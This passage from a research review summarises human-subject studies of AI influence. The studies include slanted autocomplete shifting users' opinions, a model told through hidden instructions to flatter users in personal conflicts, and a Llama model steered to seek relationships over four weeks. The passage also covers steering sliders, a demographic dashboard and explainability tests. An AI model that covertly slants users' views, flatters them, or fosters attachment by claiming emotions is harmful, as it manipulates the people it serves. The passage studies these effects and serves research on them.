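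The split between users whose views matched the assistant's and users it contradicted is also uncertain. To avoid making people commit to a position in advance, the researchers asked only at the end what participants had thought before the task. The assistant shifted those recollections by 14% of a standard deviation, so some people it persuaded may count as having agreed with it all along. Group averages also don't show whether the people who missed the slant were the ones whose opinions moved.

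Jakesch and colleagues also considered whether participants had given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Only about 14% guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so such answers are unlikely to explain much of the shift.

A follow-up tested whether telling people about the bias would protect them. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments that Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in *Science Advances*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone, another wrote with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and a third read the model's arguments as a list before writing. On a five-point scale, people who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than people who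 wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions shifted too.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could see how far each person moved without relying on recollection. People who wrote with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, and the control group didn't. Most of the assistant's users denied that it had influenced their thinking. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

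Some participants got a warning about the bias before they wrote, and others learned of it straight afterwards, but neither group shifted less. Telling people where a slant comes from therefore doesn't guarantee that they can correct for it. The strength of this evidence depends on how explicit the warning was. Dolan describes an explicit statement that the tool was biased, while Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which many users have learned to ignore. People who spot the bias in a particular sentence themselves may resist it better than people who get even an explicit warning.

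In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified for some participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the others. Afterwards, people who had talked to the approving model rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than the others did, on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour was 0.49 points lower. The differences were larger, at 2.07 and 1.34 points, in a separate experiment in which 804 people imagined themselves in a written scenario and read a single AI response.

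Cheng and colleagues looked at how participants described the model in their own words instead of asking them directly whether it was biased. This avoids the cue that a rating form gives. Some participants described their model as "objective", "fair" or free from bias, and these descriptions were about as common for the approving model as for the disapproving one.

Here, unlike in the writing experiments, there are figures for two versions of the model, but neither version was neutral. People were about as ready to call the approving model objective as the disapproving one, but the comparison doesn't show how they would have described a model that weighed both sides. The 1.03-point difference is also between approval and disapproval, so part of it may come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves. Participants rated the approving model's responses 0.46 points higher in quality,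 so they did perceive some difference, but they seem to have taken the flattery for good advice.

All three teams measured stated opinions or intentions shortly after the task, so there is less evidence of influence on what people do. It is also unclear how well the findings apply to activation steering, because a hidden instruction can make a model produce specific arguments for one side, while a steering vector for fear or warmth mostly changes the tone. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on steered models.

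### What perceptibility studies are for

A trial of influence is hard to interpret without a perceptibility study. If a steered chatbot has no effect on its users, either the steering changed the text too little or the changed text did not influence them. A manipulation check, in which human raters check whether the text has the intended property, can distinguish these explanations.

Jakesch and colleagues needed such a check because their first hidden instruction stopped working when a participant argued strongly for the opposite side. The model then followed the participant. They added a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, and raters confirmed that most of the resulting suggestions had the intended slant. For full sentences, 86% of suggestions supported the intended side, but only 62% did when the assistant completed a sentence the participant had begun, so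 participants were exposed to less slant than the 86% figure implies.

Perceptibility studies also help researchers choose a usable range of steering strengths before they start a study that exposes people to a model for weeks. Equal steps in λ within that range may not look equal to readers, as the uneven rise in disgust ratings shows. To make the steps look more even, a researcher could measure d′ between neighbouring strengths and adjust λ until the values are similar.

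The control group should get the model at λ = 0, rather than a placebo at a strength where readers perform at chance. A change that nobody can detect in a single reply can still add up across many users, as with the 50 extra expensive dinners.

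## How a steered model affects its users over four weeks

To test whether steering influences people, Kirk and colleagues steered a Llama model to seek or avoid a relationship with its user. They assigned people different steering strengths (λ), like doses in a drug trial, and followed them for four weeks.

A relationship-seeking model, as defined in the study, jokes, shows a personality, claims its own emotions and experiences, and confides in the user more as the conversation goes on. A relationship-avoiding model is cold and formal.

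### Making the vector

Three language models wrote about 5,500 test cases, which provided pairs of replies to the same prompt, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. Kirk and colleagues then trained the vector v with a method called Bidirectional Preference Optimization, which adjusts v step by step instead of subtracting one average activation from another. For each pair, the software calculates how much adding v changes the probability of the two replies:

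m = log [P(seeking | +v) / P(seeking)] − log [P(avoiding | +v) / P(avoiding)]

P(seeking) is the probability that the unsteered model writes the relationship-seeking reply, and P(seeking | +v) is that probability after adding v. If v triples the probability of the seeking reply and halves that of the avoiding one, m = log 3 − log ½ ≈ 1.79. Training pushes m up when the software adds v and down when it subtracts v, which it does in a random half of the steps, so the same vector works in both directions. Kirk and colleagues applied it at a single layer of Llama-3.1-70B.

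In automated tests, the vector also changed the model's sycophancy score, which rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Participants with a relationship-seeking model therefore probably got a more sycophantic one as well, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two traits.

### Why they did not use a prompt

Kirk and colleagues checked whether a vector is more precise than a prompt and harder for participants to undo. They had GPT-4o score replies for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. Raising λ by 1 raised the steered Llama's score by 2.39 points. An equivalent step in written instructions raised the score by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 0.78 for GPT-4o. The steeper rise means that the vector covered a wider range, but doesn't show that it gave finer control. The two methods were also tested on different models, so the comparison can't separate the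 effect of the method from that of the model.

There is stronger evidence that users cannot easily undo the steering. Simulated users asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, for example to act more like a tool. When they asked for less relationship-seeking, the prompted models' scores fell by 3.9 to 4.5 points, while the steered Llama's scores shifted by less than 0.25 points. This matters because participants have four weeks in which to tell a chatbot to be friendlier or to get to the point. However, Kirk and colleagues ran this test at λ = ±1.5, and the strongest doses in the trial were ±1, so participants may have found the weaker doses easier to override. The unsteered Llama changed about as easily as the prompted models, so the main comparisons are between positive and negative λ and exclude λ = 0.

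### The calibration study

Before the four-week study, 297 people took part in a calibration study to check the steering strengths (λ). Each participant read three prepared conversations, one from the unsteered model, one at a negative λ and one at a positive λ, and then talked to the model at a random strength. After each conversation, they rated the model on six scales from 0 to 100, such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and on three scales for coherence, clarity and grammar.

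Their ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ. Coherence showed no significant linear trend between −1 and 1, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because a linear trend can be flat even if the text gets worse at both ends of the range. Kirk and colleagues also included ±1.5 but excluded those strengths from some analyses after seeing signs that the text was breaking down. They chose five strengths for the trials: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

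λ sets the dose only on average. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that the effect of a vector can vary widely between inputs. In several of its datasets, steering produced the opposite of the intended behaviour for almost half of the inputs. The calibration study makes such a failure unlikely for the relationship-seeking vector as a whole, but two participants at λ = 0.5 may still have talked to noticeably different chatbots.

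### Twenty conversations or one

For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 adults through Prolific, in proportions that matched the UK census for age, gender and ethnicity. Participants had one conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, 20 in all. Chance decided three things for each person:

- the steering strength, from the five doses;
- the topic, which was either the participant's own emotional and personal life or UK policy, where the model had instructions to argue in favour of each proposal;
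- whether the model had a memory, in the form of summaries of the earlier conversations.

The study used every combination of the three factors, which gave 20 groups of about 100 people. Each steering dose appears equally with both topics and with and without memory, so the researchers can use all 20 groups to estimate the effect of steering. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end, and dropout did not differ detectably between conditions. If many bored participants had left the cold models, the responses of those who remained would have made these models look better than they were.

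Another 1,506 people had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, and 1,303 of them answered a survey about a month later. Kirk and colleagues drew both samples from the same pool but didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so differences between one session and 20 are weaker evidence than differences between doses.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep picking up their phones even though they enjoy them less than they used to. Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every conversation by asking participants how engaging and likeable the model was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, they asked participants how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are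 finished this week".

The table compares participants who used warm models (positive λ) with those who used cold models (negative λ). All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Perceived understanding | +10.34 |
| Reliance | +2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
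| More like a friend than a tool | +14.48 |

The comparison is with a cold model rather than an ordinary one, so part of each difference may come from people disliking coldness.

People found the warm models more engaging than the cold ones but no more helpful. The confidence interval for the difference in helpfulness runs from −1.85 to 2.29 points, which rules out all but small differences. Steering a model away from the user can still make it less useful. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) describes a character steered towards social distance that sometimes replied "Who cares about math" to a multiplication question.

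In the first session, users rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Part of the change is habituation, the fading of a response with repeated exposure, as ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session. But slightly more than half of the change came from ratings of the cold, formal models, which rose by 0.19 points per session.

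Separation distress, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.92 points per week, and faster at higher λ, though the evidence for the effect of λ is weak (p = 0.045). The rise came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model and sadness about the conversations being finished was more relevant than in the first week. The results could reflect a growing attachment, or one that formed early and that participants felt most when the study ended. Meanwhile, participants' sense that the model understood them declined, and faster at higher λ.

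These averages don't show whether the people who liked the model less were the same people who wanted it more, so Kirk and colleagues also checked how each participant's liking and wanting had changed. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23.4% of participants. This share means little on its own, because about a quarter of people would have shown the same pattern if both had changed at random. The comparison between doses is more informative, because about one more person in every 20 showed the pattern with a warm model than with a cold one.

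### The dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots an outcome against the dose. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves with up to three terms in λ:

y = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

With b₁ alone, equal increases in λ would change the outcome by the same amount. For engagingness, likeability and attachment, b₁ was positive while b₂ and b₃ were negative, so the curve rises at first and then bends down. With made-up coefficients of 8, −3 and −5, the outcome rises by 2.6 points between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, then returns to its original value by λ = 1.

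Among the five doses, engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at 0.5. The average difference of 7.40 points for engagingness therefore understates the appeal of a moderately warm model and overstates that of a very warm one. The doses are half a unit apart, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the strongest dose put people off the way almost-human robots do, because people are sceptical of a chatbot that gushes or claims to have lived through things, but they didn't test this explanation. Incoherent text is a less likely cause, given the calibration ratings. The extra flattery could also have contributed.

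People already use models whose level of relationship-seeking is in the range where the curve rises. When GPT-4.1 scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as the steered Llama at λ = 0.28.

Participants could tell whether their model remembered them (83.6% with memory, 33.0% without), but memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model. They also saw warm models as more personalised, even when the models had no memory.

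### Saying goodbye

Most of these measures are self-reports, and people who have been chatting with a friendly model may simply describe their feelings in friendlier terms. Kirk and colleagues therefore added a behavioural test. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave or stay to say goodbye to the model. Participants received the same pay either way, so those who stayed spent extra time for no extra money.

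After a month of conversations, 43.9% of participants said goodbye, compared with 28.0% after a single session. Those who said goodbye had reported more separation distress (65.6 points) than those who left without saying goodbye (35.9), which suggests that the goodbye partly reflects attachment.

On average, however, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to a warm model than to a cold one. Goodbyes were most common at moderately positive doses but also frequent at λ = −1. Kirk and colleagues think people with the coldest model may have been curious how it would handle a goodbye. Of those who said goodbye to it, 15.8% felt more negative about the model afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at the other doses. Curiosity is a reasonable explanation, but it means goodbyes aren't a reliable sign of attachment at every dose, so the behavioural evidence that warmth creates attachment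 is weaker than the self-reports.

At the end of the month, people who had used a warm model also rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in future. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, where several of Kirk's co-authors also work, says people "sought more AI companionship" while enjoying it less. However, the participants only stated an intention. The trial fixed how often they talked to the model, so it can't show whether they would have sought it out.

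### Mood, well-being and beliefs about AI

People felt slightly better (2.89 points) after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, and this benefit also shrank over the month. To measure lasting effects, Kirk and colleagues used standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

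After four weeks, the warm and cold groups differed by −0.02 standard deviations in emotional health (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 in social health (−0.04 to 0.13). The trial was large enough to make more than a very small benefit unlikely. The topic mattered more, as people who discussed their emotional lives ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.09 standard deviations.

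The four-week trial had no group without a chatbot, so the closest substitute is the single-session sample. Compared with that sample, participants who discussed their emotional lives for a month were no worse off, while those who discussed policy were 0.16 standard deviations better off. This suggests that talking about feelings did no direct harm but was less beneficial than talking about policy. This reading is tentative because participants weren't randomly assigned to one session or 20.

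Studies with other comparison groups report different results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness chatbot did better than students without it, and another in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a stranger. Both findings are compatible with the null result of Kirk and colleagues, who compared a warmer chatbot with a colder one. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and reports that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. But only 439 of 1,182 people answered the second survey, and without random assignment it is hard to know whether companionship lowers well-being or unhappy people keep seeking it.

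Kirk and colleagues also found that after a month with a warm model, people rated AI assistants in general 11.01 points higher on how conscious they seem and 4.93 points higher on whether they really are conscious or have feelings. Most participants remained sceptical. The vector was designed to make the model claim emotions and experiences, so it is not very surprising that people who read such claims for a month took them somewhat more seriously. The change in their beliefs about other AI systems is more notable.

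### What one session would have missed

Warm models were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first conversation, nearly three times their advantage in the twentieth. The gap narrowed as people tired of the warm models and got used to the cold ones. Testing only the first conversation would have shown which models people preferred, since the warm ones were still ahead at the end, but it would have missed this change. If the gap kept closing at the same rate, it would disappear after about 12 more sessions, though such trends often level off.

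A month later, people who had talked to a warm model once were also not detectably more likely than other participants to plan on AI companionship or to regard AI as conscious. A company that relied on one-session ratings would therefore overestimate a warm model's lasting appeal and overlook its effects on attachment. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on such ratings.

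### Beyond the trial's conditions

The participants were paid to talk to the model every weekday, whereas people outside a study can stop using a chatbot that bores them. Among the Character.AI users who answered the second survey, 108 of 439 no longer used chatbots. Requiring use helps measure habituation, because people who tire of the model stay in the data. But it makes the results less informative about how many people would become attached to a chatbot they were free to abandon, and Kirk and colleagues doubt whether real users would stay with a cold model long enough to warm to it. Four weeks is also short compared with how long people may keep using a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 981 people that also lasted four weeks.

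Every week, participants discussed three things with the model: a moral dilemma, whether to donate part of a £5 bonus, and whether to continue with the study. Kirk and colleagues have left their data on what participants did for a separate paper. Researchers can measure decisions with real consequences in such experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, recorded whether people signed petitions, donated money or invested a bonus.

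No group in the trial used a model prompted to be warm. The effects on people presumably come from the text they read, so a prompt that produced the same text should have the same effects. But the simulated tests suggest that a prompted model would have stopped producing that text once users asked for something else. A trial with both steered and prompted models could show how much this difference matters with real users.

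It is also uncertain how far the results extend to other models and traits. Llama-3.1-70B was much smaller than the leading models even at the time of the trial, and users might take longer to get bored with a model that converses better. For other traits, the curve could have a different shape, or users might not habituate at all. The study of social distance mentioned above steered a similar trait, but its human check had only one recorded reviewer, who compared single messages, many of which seemed about equally distant.

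Finally, participants could not change λ themselves. Someone who tired of a gushing model on the third day still had it on the twentieth.

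## Whether steering controls give users control

Unlike participants in the four-week trial, users of the restaurant slider choose the steering strength (λ) themselves. When someone drags the slider towards budget, researchers can measure three outcomes:

- Actual control: the setting changes the output, so the suggested restaurants get cheaper.
- Fit: the output matches what the user wants, so the restaurants suit her budget and taste.
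- Perceived control: the user feels in charge of what the chatbot suggests.

Actual control, suggestions that fit the user, and the feeling of control can each occur without the others. A slider that reliably finds cheaper restaurants gives a user actual control, but the suggestions fit her poorly if she mainly wants somewhere quiet. A chatbot that guesses her budget correctly gives her a good fit without any control. A slider that does nothing could make her feel in control if the next suggestion happens to be cheap.

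### A slider, a calibration step and a chatbot that learns

Bo and colleagues measured all three outcomes. Each of their 14 participants used four chatbots, all running on gemma-2-9b-it, one of Google's open models. In the plain chatbot, participants could only type what they wanted. The other three also had steering, but set its strength in different ways:

- Slider: participants chose the strength and could change it at any time.
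- Calibration: before the conversation, participants repeatedly picked the reply they preferred from replies at different strengths. The software narrowed down the strength and then kept it fixed.
- Learning: the software adjusted the strength after each message, according to how dissatisfied the participant seemed.

The learning chatbot used a sentiment classifier to estimate dissatisfaction:

dissatisfaction = 0.75 × P(negative) + 0.25 × P(neutral)

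The software then compared the message with phrases such as "I want lower cost" to decide which way to move. Suppose a participant writes "That's far too expensive" and the classifier gives probabilities of 0.8 for negative and 0.2 for neutral. The dissatisfaction score is 0.65, and the chatbot takes a fairly large step towards budget. But a purely neutral question, such as whether a restaurant has parking, scores 0.25. The software has to pick a direction for that step too, so the chatbot can drift away from what the user wants even when the user hasn't complained.

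Participants did a different task with each chatbot: choosing a gift, planning a holiday, finding a restaurant or picking recipes. Each task had its own scale, for example from budget to luxury for gifts and from child-friendly to adult for recipes. Before starting, participants rated their preference on each scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted these ratings to the slider's range of −100 to 100. Everyone used the plain chatbot first, and only the order of the other three was random, so practice may have improved the results for the steered chatbots.

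### Whether the settings changed the replies

Bo and colleagues used their program, which compares replies with Yelp reviews, to score how strongly each reply expressed a preference. They correlated these scores with the steering strength, to test whether steering actually controlled the replies, and with participants' stated preferences, to test whether the replies matched those preferences. They also compared the steering settings directly with the stated preferences.

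| | Slider | Calibration | Learning | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of strength with output | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.40 | – |
| Correlation of stated preference with output | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Setting on the same side as the stated preference | 86% | 86% | 57% | – |
| Average gap between setting and stated preference (points) | 27.8 | 41.4 | 50.1 | – |

The slider gave participants some control, and its replies matched their preferences better than the plain chatbot's did, but a correlation of 0.54 leaves much of the variation in the replies unexplained. Steering had worked more smoothly in automated tests with stock questions. Participants also typed their own requests, which could push the replies in another direction. The precision of these correlations depends on whether each data point is a reply or a person.

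Calibration had the highest correlation for fit (between replies and preferences) but almost none for control (between settings and output). This is odd, because if steering had produced the good fit, stronger settings should have gone with stronger output. One participant, P2, may partly explain the result, since P2's calibration settled on the end of the scale opposite to P2's stated preference. Someone in this position can still get the output they want through their prompts. The replies would then match their preference but contradict the setting, which raises the correlation for fit and lowers the one for control. In a study of 14 people, chance or one or two such cases can change the correlations a lot.

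Calibration can go wrong in this way because the software has no information about why someone prefers a reply. A participant might pick a list of gifts because it includes a book she likes, and the software would count this as a preference for cheap gifts. Bo and colleagues also say that participants sometimes understood a scale differently from how the system applied it.

Even with the slider, two of the 14 participants chose a setting on the opposite side from their stated preference. Bo and colleagues found this surprising, since participants had set the slider themselves. Perhaps the two misread the scale, or the task changed their minds. A rating given before a task is an imperfect measure of what someone wants during it. The learning chatbot ended on the side participants had said they preferred for only eight of the 14, about what chance would produce.

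### When steering overrides what the user types

Steering can also reduce the control users have through their prompts. In automated tests, Bo and colleagues asked five steered models questions that included a request for luxury or thrift. The request significantly changed how expensive the suggestions were only in gemma-2-9b-it, the largest of the five. This was part of the reason they chose that model for the user study.

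Steering that persists when the user asks for something else suited the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but it can be a nuisance for someone using a chatbot to plan a dinner. A correct budget setting saves her from repeating her budget in every message, but if the setting is wrong, the chatbot may keep suggesting cheap restaurants after she has asked for other options.

### Whether users felt in control

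After the tasks, participants rated each chatbot on seven-point scales. Although the slider changed the output, Bo and colleagues found no significant differences between the steered chatbots and the plain one in perceived control, satisfaction or likelihood of using the chatbot again. Only expected persistence rose, meaning that participants expected a steered chatbot to remember their preferences better. With 14 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in perceived control.

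The interviews suggest that participants' reactions differed in ways the averages don't show. One participant compared calibration to an eye test, in which the optician keeps asking which of two lenses is better. Another liked it because it spared them the back-and-forth of explaining their preferences. The learning chatbot displayed its current guess, which one person found helpful, another ignored and a third called "judgy". Someone else didn't know how the chatbot used the numbers on the slider.

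Because tastes differed so much, Bo and colleagues also compared each person's ratings of their favourite chatbot, the one they said they were most likely to use again, with their ratings of the plain chatbot. This comparison is biased towards steering. If all four chatbots were equally good and each person's ratings differed only by normally distributed noise, the highest of the four ratings would still beat the plain chatbot's by about one standard deviation on average. Ratings of satisfaction and perceived control would be inflated too, since people who want to use a chatbot again probably also rate it well on other questions.

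None of the 14 participants chose the plain chatbot as their favourite. If all four chatbots had been equally likely to be chosen, this would happen about 2% of the time (0.75¹⁴). This is some evidence that each participant preferred one of the steered chatbots, even though no single steered chatbot was clearly better on average. There could be other explanations, because participants always used the plain chatbot first and it was the only one with nothing new to try.

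Bo and colleagues warn that the plain chatbot was a relatively weak baseline. It offered no help with writing prompts, such as a template that asks about budget and taste. A user who typed "I'd like to spend under £20" might have got a better fit than the slider could give.

### A dashboard of the model's guesses about its user

An earlier system, TalkTuner, lets users control what a chatbot assumes about them. Chen, Wu and colleagues built it on a Llama 2 model and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Its dashboard shows the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and wealth, and updates them during the conversation. Users can click an arrow to set one of these attributes, for example to make the model treat them as a man.

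The software reads a guess by adding an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and applying a linear probe to the activation at the last word. For the arrows, Chen and colleagues trained a separate set of probes on activations at the end of the user's own messages. These were slightly worse at reading the guesses but better at steering. In an automated test, GPT-4 compared pairs of replies, one steered towards a female user and one towards a male user, and identified which was which. It was right for 93% of questions with the steering probes and 80% with the reading probes. For age, education and wealth, the steering probes reached 97% to 100%. These results are good evidence that the arrows control the replies, at least as GPT-4 judges it, but an arrow does not directly change the quantity that the gauge displays.

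The user study had 19 participants, mostly students or researchers, and 17 were under 35. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a holiday and an exercise plan, using a plain chatbot, the dashboard without arrows and the dashboard with arrows. After six turns, the dashboard's guesses about participants' age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), though the groups were small. The dashboard began to show one woman as a man after she said she enjoyed outdoor activities.

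Participants used the arrows to correct wrong guesses and to see how the chatbot treats other people. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, then lowered the dashboard's wealth setting, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. A woman, P8, got answers that suited her better after setting her gender to male. An accurate setting therefore doesn't always produce the most suitable answers, and P8 would have received worse advice if she had only corrected the dashboard's mistakes.

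On a seven-point scale, participants gave an average of 6.00 for wanting to use the arrows in future and 6.11 for wanting to see the guesses. They were significantly more willing to use the full dashboard than the plain chatbot. Five said, without being asked about prompting, that they preferred the arrows to it, mainly because they would not have to type long descriptions of themselves.

Chen and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the dashboard increased users' sense of control. The interviews support this for some participants, but the questionnaire had no question about how much control people felt they had. Participants answered only two questions for both the plain chatbot and the full dashboard: whether they would use the system again and whether they trusted its information. So it is unclear how many people felt more in control, or by how much.

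The dashboard both raised and lowered trust. Ten participants linked their trust to whether the guesses were correct, and some trusted the chatbot less after discovering that it gave stereotyped answers. Five said it was uncomfortable to see a machine infer their demographics, and seven raised privacy concerns. One participant said that a poor user might not like having to tell a chatbot that they are poor. Still, hiding the guesses would not stop the model from making them. P8, who disliked the stereotyped answers, said of the guesses, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

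Showing people a reading doesn't necessarily change what they do with the model. In the experiment by Karny and colleagues, people who saw the chart of traits designed chatbots with about the same traits as people who didn't. The two groups were also about equally satisfied that they had created the character they wanted (6.21 out of 7 with the chart and 5.97 without).

### Choosing which settings to offer

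Unlike the dashboard, which has four settings, a sparse autoencoder can offer thousands of features. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs*, presented at the IASDR design conference in 2025, describes an attempt to make such features usable by people without technical training. The designers used Ember, a Goodfire tool that exposes the features of a Llama 3.1 model. They argue that existing interfaces overwhelm people with options, and report from user tests that lay people got the most value from creating personas for particular uses. Their interface therefore simplifies the controls and lets users compare responses to learn what a feature does. The project provides useful evidence about what people want from an interface, but it doesn't show whether steering gives them more control than prompting does.

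Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, let the model's own variation determine the settings. Their software has a model write 30 versions of a text and records an average activation for each. It then finds the directions in which these activations vary most, using principal component analysis. Another model compares texts from the two ends of each direction and gives it a name, such as "Formality" or "Urgency". The user gets one to three sliders, which can be combined:

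h ← h + ‖h‖ (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃)

Each v has length 1, and each α is a slider setting between −1.5 and 1.5. Multiplying by ‖h‖, the length of the activation, makes a setting of 1 add a vector as long as the activation.

### Sliders compared with prompting

Mallavarapu and Gu had 16 people revise five short texts with these sliders and the same five by prompting. Both methods used the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and half the participants used the sliders first. All participants had experience writing prompts. The ratings in the table are medians on seven-point scales, and the times are averages.

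| Outcome | Prompting | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Time per text | 5.72 min | 3.22 min |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |
| Text matched what they had in mind | 5 | 6 (not significant) |

The sliders saved participants a lot of effort, with no detectable change in how well they thought they had done. Participants made slightly more changes per text with the sliders, so they saved time because each change was faster. Nobody else judged the texts, so it isn't known whether they were equally good.

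Nine people felt more in control with the sliders and seven with prompting. With so few participants, the share of similar people who would choose the sliders could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. For their own writing, eight preferred the sliders and eight preferred prompting. One person who preferred prompting wrote, "I have the freedom to explain what exactly I want". Mallavarapu and Gu conclude that saving effort and feeling in control are different outcomes, and their results support this.

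The sliders also had side effects. Participants generally agreed that the text changed as they expected, but they did not generally agree that each slider changed only what its label described. All 16 said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. Some preferences may form only once users see the options, which makes fit harder to define.

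Participants in the slider condition were told to rely on the sliders, although the full system also accepts prompts. This probably lowered their sense of control. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that adds controls to the prompt itself. A user can turn the word "funny" in a prompt into a slider, or "3 paragraphs" into a counter, and still edit the rest of the text. The software applies these settings by adjusting the probabilities of the next token, not the model's activations.

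Zhang and colleagues measured fit by giving 12 people finished texts and asking them to reproduce each one as closely as possible. Each text had four target properties, such as a formal tone or a manager as its audience. This avoids having to judge what somebody privately wanted. One rater scored the results without knowing which method had produced them, and a second rater checked the scores. People met an average of 3.61 of the four targets with the controls and 3.31 with prompting alone, a difference of about one target for every three texts. Their sense of control rose much more, from 4.08 to 6.25 on a seven-point scale.

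People felt more in control when sliders supplemented their prompts, but were divided when sliders mostly replaced them. Participants' comments fit this pattern. Several of Mallavarapu and Gu's participants asked for a mixture of the two methods, and eight of Zhang and colleagues' 12 said prompting alone was often better for simple tasks. The comparison is only suggestive, because Zhang and colleagues' system also proposed preferences, kept a version history and highlighted the words each control had influenced, any of which could have made people feel more in control.

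Neither study compares sliders with very good prompting. Both used small models, which probably follow subtle instructions less well than the leading commercial ones, and neither gave the prompting group templates or suggestions. The advantage of the sliders may also have little to do with steering. Mallavarapu and Gu showed lists of possible sliders to eight other people, who judged 81% of the ones from the model's activations useful, compared with 84% of the ones an ordinary chatbot had proposed.

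A fairer test would give everyone the same slider and vary what it does. The slider would change λ for some participants and, for others, insert an instruction such as "make this slightly more formal" into a hidden prompt. The hidden prompt might do worse at intermediate levels, as prompting did in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*. If users couldn't tell the two sliders apart, developers could use hidden prompts to offer the same control on closed models, whose activations they can't access.

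## Whether people can predict what the model will do

Before she moves the restaurant slider, a user who understands it knows roughly what the chatbot will suggest. Researchers can test her understanding by asking her for predictions and comparing them with what the chatbot then does.

Asking people whether they understand a model only measures whether they feel they understand it. A fluent explanation may convince someone that they understand a model without helping them predict its next answer. Someone who has used a model for months may predict its replies well without knowing how it works.

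Simulatability is how accurately a person can predict a model's output, or one of its activations, from an explanation. Some predictions are easy without help, so the value of an explanation lies in the gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A gain near zero can mean that the explanation is useless or that people were already predicting well, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out. A negative gain means the explanation misled people.

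### Which explanations help people predict

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured this gain for five kinds of explanation. Their participants, 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, predicted the outputs of small neural networks. Some networks labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and others used personal records to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year.

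In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its output for new inputs. They went back to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do with an edited version of the input. They did this once without an explanation of the original output and once with it. (In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, people propose the edit themselves.)

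Two precautions made these tests stricter than earlier ones. First, participants never saw an explanation of the output they had to predict, because some explanations show the model's predicted probability, which would reveal the answer. Second, the model was wrong on half of the forward test inputs, so a participant who ignored the model and judged every review correctly would have scored 50%.

The five methods were:

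- LIME, which gives each word or field a weight;
- Anchor, which states a rule under which the model almost always gives the same output;
- Prototype, which shows the most similar example the model has learned;
- Decision boundary, which edits the input step by step until the output flips;
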